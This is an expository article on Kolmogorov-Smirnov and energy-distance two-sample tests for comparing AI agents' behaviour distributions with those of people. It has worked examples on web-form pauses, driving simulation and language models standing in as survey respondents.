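# Kolmogorov-Smirnov and energy-distance tests for comparing an AI agent's behaviour with human behaviour

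## What a two-sample test of behaviour asks

A two-sample test is a statistical procedure for judging whether two sets of observations could have come from the same probability distribution. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares samples of single numbers by finding the largest gap between their cumulative curves. The energy-distance test works for numbers or vectors and uses the average distances between observations. Either test can compare people's behaviour with that of an AI agent, a program that carries out a task by taking one action after another on a website, in a game or in a simulator. One sample comes from people doing a task and the other from the agent doing the same task.

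### Trajectories, policies and behaviour distributions

Such a comparison uses trajectories. A trajectory is the ordered record of what one person or agent saw and did in one attempt at a task. On a web form, it might contain the page as it first loaded, a click on the name field, a pause, some typing, the page's response, and so on until submission. The policy is the rule for choosing the actions. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first chapter of an online introduction to reinforcement learning, distinguishes deterministic policies, which always produce the same action in the same situation, from stochastic ones, which give each possible action a probability.

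A policy at work on a set of tasks produces some trajectories often, others rarely and most of them never. These probabilities make up the behaviour distribution. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, write it as follows for agents that run on a large language model:

$$P(\tau) = w(x)\, p_0(o_0 \mid x) \prod_{t<T} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\, E(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

Here τ is the trajectory, x is the task and w(x) is the frequency of that task. The agent's first observation is o₀, and h_t is everything it has seen and done up to step t. The policy π gives the probability of the next action a_t, and E gives the probability of the environment's response. If an agent opens the date field first with probability 0.6 and then waits more than a second with probability 0.5, and the page always responds in the same way, then trajectories that begin like this have a total probability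 of 0.3.

Only the factors π depend on the agent. If an agent and a person faced different forms, or the same form on a fast and a slow server, their behaviour distributions would differ even with the same policy. When the tasks and the environment are the same for both, their factors cancel in the ratio of the two probabilities, and any remaining difference comes from the policies.

Each person has their own policy, and the behaviour distribution of a human population is the average of its members' distributions. An agent that imitated one person perfectly would still differ from the population, typically because its behaviour would vary too little.

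### Reasons to compare distributions

Developers mostly evaluate agents by outcome, such as how often they finish a task or win a game. These measures miss differences in how agents reach the same outcome. *Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026), which argues for behavioural tests of AI agents, describes two hypothetical negotiators who obtain the same discount, one by looking for shared values and the other by making threats. Fujikawa and colleagues report a real case in which eleven agents all completed the same task in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, some by a short route and others by longer ones.

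In simulated driving, matching the human distribution is an explicit goal. Developers test self-driving cars among simulated road users, and the results mean little if those road users don't drive like people. Replayed recordings of real drivers never deviate from their planned route, so they look more aggressive than the drivers were, while simple rule-based drivers yield too readily. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines realistic agents as those that match the distribution of scenarios in real-world driving. Collision rates could not measure realism, because a policy that never moves the car can reduce them to zero.

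A task score can hide differences of this kind. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained driving policies by self-play, in which one policy controls every car in the simulation. Among replayed human traffic, policies trained without human data reached their goals safely in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 96.8% for policies that also had 30 minutes of human driving as a guide. But the policies without human data caused collisions three times as often (2.1% against 0.7%), and could drive through narrow gaps where the others waited.

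Builders of chatbots and customer-service agents have a similar need, because they train and test their systems on simulated users, which are language models playing the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that service agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulated users were wordier and more polite, and they volunteered all the relevant information at the start. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. On coding tasks, the divergence between two sets of real users was 0.028, while the divergence between simulators and real users ranged from 0.246 to 0.608.

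Game developers want characters that players find believable. Colbert and Saeedi (2022), in *Human-Like Navigation Behavior*, cite evidence that human-like characters increase players' engagement, and object that developers mostly judge believability by skill. A small user study in *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026) suggests that skill and believability are only loosely connected. Fifteen people played against three kinds of agent and picked the most human-like. Nine chose the agent that won most often against human teams (25.6% of episodes), five chose the agent that won least often (1.1%), and one person chose the third agent (13.3%).

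Website operators hope to find a difference between agents and people so that they can recognise automated visitors. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website that records how visitors type, scroll and move the mouse. Fifty-six students and seven AI browsing agents used it to book flights, shop and post in a forum. The students did each task three times, and each agent completed 1,000 trials in all. Three agents that typed key by key averaged 1 to 10 milliseconds between keystrokes, far less than the students.

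### The null hypothesis, the p-value and power

Chance complicates all of these comparisons. Two groups of 40 people from the same town will differ somewhat in how long they pause on a web form, and an agent that behaved exactly like them would differ from either group by about as much. A divergence such as the one Mehri and colleagues report measures the size of a gap, while a two-sample test also assesses whether chance alone could easily produce a gap that large.

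The null hypothesis is that agent and human observations come from the same distribution. Colbert and Saeedi state it for whole trajectories, but in practice the test compares a feature, which is a number or vector computed from a trajectory or a single step, such as the length of a pause. If the agent and the humans share a behaviour distribution, every feature has the same distribution for both. A match on one feature does not show that they share a behaviour distribution, because an agent could match the distribution of people's pauses exactly and still click on different things.

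The analyst uses the features to compute a test statistic, a number that tends to grow with the difference between the samples. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016), a guide to common misreadings, adds that every other assumption behind the calculation must also be true, a condition textbooks often omit. A small p-value means that the data would be unusual under the whole set of assumptions, but it does not show which of them is false. The p-value is also not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, because the calculation assumes that it is. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found such misreadings widespread even among people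 with advanced statistical training.

The analyst sets a threshold in advance, usually 5%, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below it. The false-positive rate is how often the test rejects a true null hypothesis, and the threshold is the nominal rate, the one the test is designed to have. If 100 teams each used a 5% threshold to compare two groups of people from the same population, about five would report a difference that does not exist. The 5% is the error rate over many such comparisons, not the chance that a particular rejection is mistaken.

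Power is how often the test rejects the null hypothesis when a specified difference exists, for instance when the agent's pauses are a fifth shorter than people's. It rises with the size of the difference and the sample size, so any figure for power must specify both. It also depends on the statistic, since some statistics respond to a shift in the average and others to a change in spread. Researchers often plan for 80% power. Even then, as Greenland and colleagues calculate, two identical studies of a real difference will both detect it only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and 32% of the time only one will detect it. So a test that fails to reject may mean that the agent resembles people, or only that the study was too small.

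### Tests without an assumed shape

Many classical tests assume that the data follow a distribution of known shape, most often the normal distribution's bell curve, and compare a few summary numbers, such as the mean. Behavioural data often have other shapes. Pauses, for example, cannot be shorter than zero, and most are brief while a few are very long. Wang and colleagues chose tests to suit their features, many of which they noted were not normally distributed and might vary more in one group than in another.

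The Kolmogorov-Smirnov and energy-distance tests are nonparametric, meaning that they don't assume the data follow a distribution of a particular shape. They don't need this assumption because, if the null hypothesis is true and the observations are independent, any other assignment of the labels "agent" and "human" to the same data was equally likely. Statisticians call such observations exchangeable. To use this property in a permutation test, the analyst shuffles the labels many times, recomputes the statistic after each shuffle, and checks where the real value falls among the shuffled ones. Suppose that 12 of 999 shuffles give a statistic at least as large as the real one. *PTED* (Stone, 2026), a paper on software for the energy-distance test, counts the real labelling as one more arrangement, which here gives a p-value of 13/1,000, or 0.013.

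Greenland and colleagues point out that nonparametric tests, like any other method, still depend on random sampling or randomisation, and that these conditions are easy to write down but hard to satisfy.

### From recorded sessions to a verdict

Suppose a firm wants to know whether its browsing agent fills in a web form the way people do. It recruits 40 people to complete the form once each and runs the agent on the same form 40 times. A script in the page logs the time of every action, and each session yields 200 pauses between actions. The firm then has 40 sessions, or 8,000 pauses, for people and the same number for the agent.

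The firm first chooses the tasks and the people, and these choices determine what "human" means in the result. If the 40 people are students booking a flight, the test compares the agent with students booking flights. The firm then records trajectories from the agent and the people under the same conditions and computes a feature from them. It could use the mean pause in each session, which gives 40 numbers per side, or every pause, which gives 8,000. Next, it computes the test statistic and obtains the statistic's distribution under the null hypothesis, either from a formula or by shuffling labels. It uses these to calculate the p-value, which it compares with the 5% threshold.

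Colbert and Saeedi followed the same steps with a maze game. They recorded the positions of human players and artificial agents as they collected tokens in randomly generated mazes. They sampled short stretches of movement from each episode and shifted every stretch to a common starting point, so that only the movement counted. Their statistic came from the maximum mean discrepancy, a family of distances that includes the energy distance. To estimate its distribution under the null hypothesis, they pooled the human and agent stretches and drew repeatedly from the pool.

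The resulting p-value has its stated meaning only under certain conditions. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Smirnov test* lists the conditions for the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, and Stone gives nearly the same ones for the energy-distance test. Greenland and colleagues add another about how the analysis is conducted.

- Within each sample, the observations are independent. Once the distribution is known, the length of one pause gives no further clue to the length of another.
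- The two samples are independent of each other. A study that gives each agent run the goal of one particular person, as Mehri and colleagues do with their simulators, gives up this condition.
- All observations in a sample come from one fixed distribution. An update to the agent after the twentieth run could break this.
- The analyst fixes the features and the rest of the analysis before seeing the data.

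The classical Kolmogorov-Smirnov test also requires a continuous distribution, in which two observations never have the same value. Real logs contain ties, for example because a script rounds pauses to the millisecond. The statistics package StatsDirect handles ties by calculating the p-value from all possible relabellings of the data, including tied values, according to its manual page *Two Sample Smirnov Test*.

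In the web-form example, the independence condition determines how many observations the firm has. Forty people who took part separately can plausibly count as 40 independent observations. Counting the 8,000 pauses instead would seem to make the test far more sensitive, but each person produced 200 of them, and pauses from the same person are not independent because a slow typist repeatedly makes long ones.

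## The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

Andrey Kolmogorov and Nikolai Smirnov developed the test that bears their names in the 1930s.

### The empirical distribution function and D

The cumulative curve of a sample is its empirical distribution function. For each value x, it gives the share of the sample that is at most x. With n human observations x₁, …, xₙ and m agent observations y₁, …, yₘ, the two functions are

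$$F_n(x) = \frac{\#\{i : x_i \le x\}}{n}, \qquad G_m(x) = \frac{\#\{j : y_j \le x\}}{m}$$

and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest vertical gap between them, is

$$D = \max_x |F_n(x) - G_m(x)|$$

Each function starts at 0, jumps at every observation and reaches 1 at the largest. Neither changes between observations, so they only need to be compared at the observed values. Suppose three people pause for 1, 2 and 3 seconds on a web form and an agent pauses for 2, 4 and 6 seconds.

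| Pause of at most | People | Agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 seconds | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 seconds | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 seconds | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 6 seconds | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All of the people's pauses last 3 seconds or less, but only a third of the agent's do. This is the largest gap between the two curves, so D = 2/3. D is 0 when the curves coincide and 1 when the samples do not overlap.

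### From D to a p-value

For continuous data, D depends only on the order of the human and agent observations when they are sorted together. If the agent's longest pause had been 60 seconds instead of 6, or if the analyst had replaced every pause with its logarithm, D would still be 2/3. From the smallest observation to the largest, the gap between the two empirical distribution functions moves by 1/n in one direction at each human observation and by 1/m in the other at each agent observation, however far apart the observations are.

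Under the null hypothesis, independent observations are exchangeable, so every sequence of labels is equally likely. The distribution of D can then be found by counting sequences, and it is the same for pauses, cursor speeds or any other continuous feature. With three observations in each sample and no ties, there are 20 sequences. D equals 1 in only two of them, where all the observations from one sample come first. The smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.1, so with samples of this size the test can never reject the null hypothesis at the 5% threshold.

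For larger samples a computer can do the counting. Exact p-values have become feasible for much larger samples than before, according to *Numerically more stable computation of the p-values* (2021), which also gives a way to avoid the rounding errors that build up in long calculations. The older route is Smirnov's large-sample formula. As both samples grow, with the ratio of their sizes approaching a constant, the null hypothesis implies that

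$$P\left(D\sqrt{\frac{nm}{n+m}} > z\right) \to 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} (-1)^{k-1} e^{-2k^2z^2}$$

The right-hand side equals 0.05 when z is 1.358. At the 5% level, the test therefore rejects when

$$D > 1.358\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}$$

For 40 people and 40 agent runs, the threshold is 0.304. Quadrupling both samples to 160 halves it to 0.152. The formula would give 0.021 for the 8,000 pauses in the web-form example, but it does not apply to them because they are not independent.

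The formula is an approximation, and *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026) warns that it can be poor for finite samples, whereas a permutation test is exact. With 40 observations in each sample, the approximation is good, but D can only be a multiple of 1/40. It therefore jumps from 0.300, where the exact p-value is 0.054, to 0.325, where it is 0.029. A nominal 5% test at this sample size therefore has a false-positive rate of 2.9%.

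*Some notes on biasedness and unbiasedness of two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (2011) gives a case with unequal sample sizes in which the two distributions differ, yet a test at the 5% level rejects only 4.5% of the time. The shortfall is small, but it is a reason to collect equal numbers of human and agent sessions when possible.

### Shifts, tails and spread

D is most useful for finding a shift, in which one side's values are generally higher than the other's. If both distributions are normal with the same spread and the agent's mean is 0.8 standard deviations higher, the largest gap between the true cumulative curves is 0.31, just above the threshold for 40 a side. This gap occurs halfway between the two means, where observations are dense.

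Differences in the tails produce much smaller gaps. Suppose 5% of people's pauses last longer than ten seconds, perhaps because people look away from the screen, and the agent's never do. If the distributions are otherwise almost the same, the gap is about 0.05. The threshold falls to 0.05 only at about 1,475 independent observations on each side. The test uses the same threshold along the whole curve, and random variation in the middle, where it is greatest, largely determines that threshold. An observer who watched for long pauses might notice the difference with far fewer observations.

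Differences in spread are also hard to find. Take an agent whose feature has the same mean as the human one but only 0.49 times the standard deviation, and suppose that both distributions are normal. The cumulative curves cross at the mean, so the gap there is zero. It is largest where the two bell curves have equal height. If s is the ratio of the standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution, this happens at

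$$x = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/s)}{1/s^2 - 1}}$$

human standard deviations on either side of the mean, and D is Φ(x/s) − Φ(x). For s = 0.49, x is 0.67. About 74.9% of human values and 91.5% of agent values lie below that point, so D ≈ 0.166.

With 40 sessions on each side, the threshold of 0.304 is nearly twice this gap of 0.166. The threshold falls to 0.166 at about 134 sessions a side. Smaller samples can still detect the difference, because chance can push the observed D over the threshold, but a study with 40 sessions a side could easily miss an agent that varies half as much as people do.

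The same difference can be easier to detect with a different feature, such as each observation's distance from the mean of both samples combined. Values far above and far below the mean then count together, and the gap doubles to 0.331, which exceeds the threshold for 40 observations per sample. This is legitimate only if the analyst chose the feature before looking at the data.

### Language models as survey respondents

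The ratio of 0.49 comes from *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026), a study of language models that stand in for people in surveys. It compared the models' answers with those of real participants in four public datasets. Two of them, the Megastudy and Twin-2K-500, draw on the same pool of participants, whom the model imitated using their earlier survey answers. SocSci210 collects 210 social science experiments, and ANES is a survey about the 2016 US election. For each question, or "item", the researchers divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the human answers.

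| Dataset | Model | Participants | Items | Median spread ratio | Items with less spread than human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | GPT-4.1 | 1,728 | 133 | 0.63 | 94.7% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 2,057 | 49 | 0.58 | 83.7% |
| SocSci210 | Socrates | 55,751 | 556 | 0.49 | 92.4% |
| ANES | GPT-3 | 4,256 | 4 | 0.99 | 50.0% |

Socrates is a smaller model that its developers trained on 170 of the SocSci210 experiments. The figures in the table are for the other 40. They exclude 28 outcomes on which the model gave every participant the same answer, so they slightly understate how uniform its answers were. But Ahn and colleagues ran Socrates at temperature zero, where a model always gives its most probable answer, while its developers had used a setting that allows some randomness. This change may explain part of the narrowing. None of the four models is current.

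The SocSci210 data contain an average of about 577 pairs of human and model answers per outcome. If these were independent samples, the threshold for D would be about 0.08, so the test would easily detect a gap of 0.166. Ahn and colleagues plot their Kolmogorov-Smirnov results, corrected for the number of items, but don't state what share of items differed. They give a share for a related comparison, which divides the distance between two distributions into parts due to mean, spread and remaining shape. After correction, the shape differed significantly on 96% of SocSci210 outcomes and 97% of Megastudy items. The normal example with equal means is therefore simpler than the real data, where the model's answers differed from people's in more than their spread.

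D can also serve simply as a measure of distance. Ahn and colleagues cite Maier and colleagues, who reported 1 − D for simulated consumers. When the models gave direct ratings on a numbered scale, 1 − D was between 0.26 and 0.46, so D was between 0.54 and 0.74. When the models answered in words and the researchers converted the text to ratings, D fell to as little as 0.08. Much of the original gap came from how the researchers asked for an answer.

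Most validation studies would not detect such differences, because they compare averages. Of the 52 studies in Ahn and colleagues' review that proposed and tested simulated respondents, 35 compared only means. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) show why that can mislead. They asked language models to repeat a 2010 experiment on instant noodle purchases in Korea. For the quantity purchased, no model came closer to the human distributions than a baseline that ignored the experimental conditions and used the pooled distribution of all human answers. Some models that matched the human means well were further from the human distributions than this baseline.

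A model's answers can vary nearly as much as people's and still have the wrong averages. In the Megastudy, additional training on people's earlier answers raised the median spread ratio from 0.63 to 0.93, but the average error in the item means rose from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale. D would register errors in both the spread and the mean, but it would not show which had caused a gap. It would also stay the same if the model's answers were matched to the wrong participants, because it compares only the two collections of answers.

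### Ties and discrete actions

Survey answers, click counts and rounded times contain ties, so the counting argument for continuous data no longer holds. In the worked example, one person and the agent both paused for 2 seconds. Their order has no meaning, so a gap that appears only between these two observations does not count. Without ties, D would be at least 2/3 in 12 of the 20 label sequences, giving a p-value of 0.6. With the actual values, it is at least 2/3 in only 8 of the 20, so the correct p-value is 0.4.

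Software that assumes continuous data therefore tends to return p-values that are too large, so the test rejects too rarely. An agent can pass as human-like for this reason alone. *Detecting changes in maps of gamma spectra with Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests* (2015) describes the problem in radiation measurements, where detectors create ties by sorting energies into bins. No corrected table can solve it for every dataset because, as *Testing Conditional Stochastic Dominance at Target Points* (2025) points out, the distribution of D under the null hypothesis depends on the number and position of the ties.

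A permutation test avoids the problem because it keeps the actual values, including ties. *The power of visualizing distributional differences* (2024) recommends this version for small samples and for data that are not continuous. But it corrects only for ties. In the radiation study, both versions gave p-values that were too small for comparisons of larger areas of the map. The permutation test was further off, apparently because ties had partly offset another error in the standard test.

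Ties can also make a program compute D itself wrongly. The simplest code goes through the sorted list and updates the gap after every observation, which produces false gaps when values are tied. If all 40 people and all 40 agent runs need exactly five clicks, the samples are identical and D is 0. But this kind of code may count all 40 people before it reaches the first agent run, and return a D of 1. Updating the gap only after the last observation with a given value fixes the error.

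Many actions have no natural order. Suppose that 16 of 40 people first click on a menu, 8 on a banner and 16 on a search box, while the agent does so in 8, 24 and 8 of its 40 runs. If the elements are ordered as they appear on the page, D is 0.2, below the threshold. If they are ordered alphabetically, the banner comes first, with 20% of people against 60% of agent runs, and D is 0.4, above the threshold. D is the wrong statistic for such data because the result depends on an arbitrary order. A chi-squared test compares the counts in each category and does not need an order.

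### Several features at once

A similar difficulty arises when the analyst wants to compare two features together, such as the length of a pause and the curvature of the mouse movement after it. With one feature, it makes no difference whether the analyst counts the observations below each value or those above it. The two shares add up to one, so the gap is the same. With two features there are four corners from which to count, and they can give different answers. In this example each feature has only two values:

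| | Short pause, straight path | Short pause, curved path | Long pause, straight path | Long pause, curved path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Agent | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |

The largest gap between the two samples depends on the corner from which the analyst starts counting. Starting from short pauses and straight paths, the analyst compares 30% of one sample with 40% of the other for that combination, 60% with 50% for all short pauses, and 60% with 50% for all straight paths. The largest gap is 0.1. Starting from long pauses and curved paths gives 10% against 40%, a gap of 0.3. *Validation of Bayesian posterior distributions using a multidimensional Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (2014) puts the number of independent shares around each point at 2ᵈ − 1 for d features, which is 3 for two features and 1,023 for ten. The energy distance uses distances between observations,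 so it does not require choosing a corner.

The two best-known extensions of D come from astronomy, where researchers compare the positions of stars or galaxies. In two dimensions, Peacock's (1983) method draws a vertical and a horizontal line through the data and compares the shares of the two samples in each of the four resulting quadrants. It repeats this for every pairing of an observed horizontal value with an observed vertical one, then takes the largest gap. For 40 people and 40 agent runs, there can be 6,400 pairings. The amount of computation makes the method hard to extend beyond two dimensions, according to *Are Made and Missed Different?* (2024), a comparison of basketball shots.

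Fasano and Franceschini (1987) reduced the computation by placing the crossing point only on observations (80 in this example). They find the largest gap over the points of the first sample and the largest over the points of the second, then average the two. *Efficient and Stable Multi-Dimensional Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance* (2025) cites evidence that the results are similar to Peacock's.

Neither version keeps the main advantage of the one-dimensional test, which is that its null distribution is the same for all continuous data. Peacock found in simulations that the distribution of his statistic was almost independent of the data's distribution. Fasano and Franceschini's thresholds, also from simulations, depend on the correlation between the features, and *A comparative study of host galaxy properties* (2020) notes that they are valid only if this correlation is similar in both samples.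 This is a problem when comparing agents with people, because a different correlation may be what distinguishes the agent, as in the table above. Shuffling the labels gives a valid p-value without this condition.

In practice, it is simpler to test each feature separately and correct for the number of tests. If an agent behaves exactly like people and the analyst tests 20 independent features at the 5% level without a correction, the chance of at least one false positive is up to 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The Bonferroni correction divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% here, and keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5% even when the features are related. It also lowers power, because D must be larger to reject. With 40 observations in each group, the large-sample threshold for D rises from 0.304 to 0.409.

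The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Ahn and colleagues used for their comparison of shapes, is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 1/20 of 5%, the second with 2/20 of 5%, and so on. It rejects every null hypothesis up to and including the one with the last p-value at or below its limit. This controls the expected share of false positives among the rejections, so it suits an analyst who wants a list of features to investigate and can accept a few mistakes on it.

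Both corrections work poorly with small samples, because D then has few possible values. *Improved q-values for discrete uniform and homogeneous tests* (2020) finds that Kolmogorov-Smirnov p-values are coarser than those of some other permutation tests. With five observations in each sample and no ties, the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or 0.8%. A Bonferroni correction for 20 features requires 0.25%, so no feature could be significant, even if the agent's values and the human values did not overlap.

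Separate tests also miss differences in how features combine. In the table of pauses and paths, the true D is 0.1 for both pause length and curvature. Tests on 40 sessions per group would probably detect no difference in either feature, even though the agent combines long pauses with curved paths four times as often as people do.

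## The energy-distance test

The energy-distance test can compare several features at once because it treats each session, with all its features, as a single point. It compares the distances between human and agent points with the distances between points within each group.

### Definition

Let X and X′ be independent draws from the human distribution, and Y and Y′ independent draws from the agent's. With |X − Y| for the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance and E for the average over all possible draws, the definition is

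$$D^2 = 2E|X-Y| - E|X-X'| - E|Y-Y'|$$

D² here is not the square of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov D. *Energy distance* (Rizzo and Székely, 2016) reserves the term "energy distance" for the square root of D², while others use it for D² itself, as the rest of this section does. The choice doesn't affect p-values, because a larger D² always has a larger square root.

Gábor Székely presented the idea in lectures in the mid-1980s and took the name "energy" from Newton's potential energy, which also depends on the distance between bodies. He and Maria Rizzo published the two-sample test in 2004. In *On a new multivariate two-sample test*, Baringhaus and Franz (2004) independently proposed a test that uses half of the same quantity. They found it about as powerful as the classical t-test at detecting a shift between normal distributions, which the t-test was designed to do.

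If the two distributions are equal, all three averages in the formula are equal and D² is zero. The converse is harder to show. Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *Energy statistics*, prove it by rewriting D² for d features as

$$D^2 = \frac{1}{c_d}\int \frac{|\hat f(t)-\hat g(t)|^2}{|t|^{d+1}}\,dt$$

where c_d is a constant and f̂ and ĝ are the characteristic functions of the two distributions. A characteristic function is a transform that determines its distribution completely. Nothing under the integral can be negative, so D² is zero only if the two functions agree everywhere, which makes the distributions identical.

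The proof requires finite means and Euclidean distance, and the guarantee fails for some other distances. With squared distances, for example, the expression reduces to twice the squared distance between the two means, so an agent with the same average as humans but half the spread would be at distance zero from them.

The energy distance also depends on how features combine. If each feature in the earlier table of pauses and mouse paths is coded as 0 or 1, D² is 0.02 for pause length alone and 0.02 for curvature alone, but 0.12 for the two together.

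### A small example

Suppose again that three people pause for 1, 2 and 3 seconds and an agent pauses for 2, 4 and 6 seconds. The nine distances between a human pause and an agent pause add up to 20 seconds, so their average is 2.22 seconds. The average distance within each sample depends on whether the analyst pairs every observation with itself, at a distance of zero.

| | Self-pairs counted | Self-pairs left out |
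|---|---|---|
| Average distance between people and agent | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| Average distance among people | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| Average distance among agent runs | 1.78 | 2.67 |
| D² | 1.78 | 0.44 |

Székely and Rizzo include self-pairs when they average the distances within each sample, so D² is never negative. But each self-pair has a distance of zero, which lowers those averages and makes D² too large on average. Stone leaves self-pairs out in PTED, the software for this test, which removes the bias but occasionally makes D² negative. When the samples are the same size, both versions give the same p-value in a permutation test.

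### The permutation test

Neither 1.78 nor 0.44 means much until the analyst knows what values chance would produce. With three observations on each side, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the analyst can list them all.

| Number of relabellings | D² with self-pairs | D² without self-pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.56 | 2.67 |
| 6, including the actual one | 1.78 | 0.44 |
| 12 | 0.89 | −0.67 |

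Eight of the 20 values are at least as large as the actual one, so the p-value is 0.4, the same as for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on these data. The table also shows the bias from including self-pairs, since the 20 values average 1.42 with them and exactly zero without them.

Swapping all the "human" and "agent" labels leaves D² unchanged. With three observations on each side, the 20 relabellings therefore form ten pairs with equal values, and the p-value cannot fall below 2/20 = 0.1, the same minimum as for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. With four on each side, there are 70 relabellings and the minimum is 2/70, or about 0.029. Four is therefore the smallest equal sample size at which the test can reject at the 5% level.

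The firm's 40 human and 40 agent sessions can be relabelled in about 10²³ ways, too many to try them all, so it has to draw some at random. *Computationally efficient permutation tests for the multivariate two-sample problem* (Chaibub Neto, 2024) sets out the standard procedure. The firm would pool all 80 sessions, label 40 at random as "human" and the rest as "agent", and recalculate D². It would do this, say, 999 times. Adding the D² from the actual labelling gives 1,000 values, and the p-value is the share of them at least as large as the actual one.

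If the null hypothesis is true and the sessions are exchangeable, the actual labelling is equivalent to another random labelling, so its D² is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 values. The chance that it lands in the top 50 is therefore 5%, or slightly less if there are ties. This argument uses no large-sample approximation, so it holds for four sessions as well as for 4,000, and statisticians call the test exact for this reason. Exactness guarantees only the limit on false positives, so a small study can still have very little power.

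Unlike the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the energy distance has no single table of thresholds, because its distribution under the null hypothesis depends on the distribution of the data. A general bound can provide a threshold without resampling, but it is very cautious. In simulations from *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (Sejdinovic et al., 2013), a test based on this bound had a false-positive rate below 1% at a nominal rate of 5%. Resampling the data kept the rate between 5.0% and 5.2%.

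Rizzo and Székely warn that permutation tests do not apply to time series, whose observations are not exchangeable. The firm should therefore shuffle the labels of its 80 sessions rather than those of the 16,000 pauses.

The samples can differ in size, but a very small one limits the result. If the firm had only one agent run to compare with 40 people, the test would reduce to ranking the 41 sessions by their total distance from all the others. Stone shows that the p-value could then never be below 1/41, or 0.024, however strange the run. Recruiting more people would not help much, because a single rank gives little information.

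### The whole gap instead of the largest

For a single feature, the energy distance and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic both compare the two cumulative curves, F and G. Székely and Rizzo give the identity

$$D^2 = 2\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} (F(x)-G(x))^2\,dx$$

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test takes the largest gap, while the energy distance adds up the squared gaps along the whole axis. In the small example, the gap is 1/3 from 1 to 3 seconds, 2/3 from 3 to 4 seconds, and 1/3 from 4 to 6 seconds. Multiplying each squared gap by the length of its interval and adding the results gives 8/9. Doubling this gives 1.78, the value with self-pairs.

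D² therefore depends on the length of a gap as well as its height. Lengthening the agent's longest pause from 6 to 60 seconds leaves the Kolmogorov-Smirnov D unchanged but raises D² from 1.78 to 13.78. The p-value stays at 0.4 because the longer pause adds the same 12 units to D² under all 20 relabellings, which keeps them in the same order.

For the agent with the human mean but 0.49 times the human standard deviation, again with normal distributions, the averages have a simple form. If s is the ratio of the standard deviations,

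$$D^2 = 2\sqrt{\frac{2(1+s^2)}{\pi}} - \frac{2(1+s)}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

in units of the human standard deviation. For s = 0.49 this is 1.777 − 1.681, or about 0.096. An agent with the human spread and a mean 0.8 standard deviations higher would have a D² of 0.35.

A value of 0.096 is hard to judge on its own. If the analyst counted self-pairs, samples of 40 people and 40 runs of this agent would give 0.138 on average, while two groups of 40 people would give 0.056. Rizzo and Székely suggest dividing D² by 2E|X − Y|, which gives a number between 0 and 1, and for this agent it is 0.054. This ratio can be compared across features with different units, but it does not show whether chance could explain the difference.

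Guchenko (2026) simulated such a difference in *Goodness of Fit Tests Based on Joint Densities of Multiple Sample Statistics* by drawing 30 values from a normal distribution and 42 from one with half the standard deviation, 100 times for each test. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected the difference 35% of the time, the energy-distance test 61%, and a permutation test that combined the mean, variance and two measures of shape 77%. With 100 repetitions, each figure could be off by about ten percentage points.

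The energy distance did not always outperform Kolmogorov-Smirnov. When one distribution's standard deviation was 1.5 times the other's, the energy distance detected the difference in only 9% of cases and Kolmogorov-Smirnov in 10%, while the combined test detected it in 49%. An analyst who suspects in advance that an agent varies too little or too much has good reason to choose a statistic that measures variation directly.

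### The link to maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Colbert and Saeedi used for their maze game, starts from a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two observations are. Its square is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = E\,k(X,X') + E\,k(Y,Y') - 2E\,k(X,Y)$$

which is large when observations are more similar within the two samples than between them. Statisticians developed the energy distance and machine-learning researchers the MMD, and the exact relation between them remained open until Sejdinovic and colleagues worked it out. They turn distance into similarity with the kernel

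$$k(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|x-z_0| + |y-z_0| - |x-y|\right)$$

where z₀ is any fixed reference point. Substituting this into the formula for MMD² makes all the terms with z₀ cancel. What remains is half of D², so the energy distance is exactly twice the squared MMD with this kernel, for any number of features.

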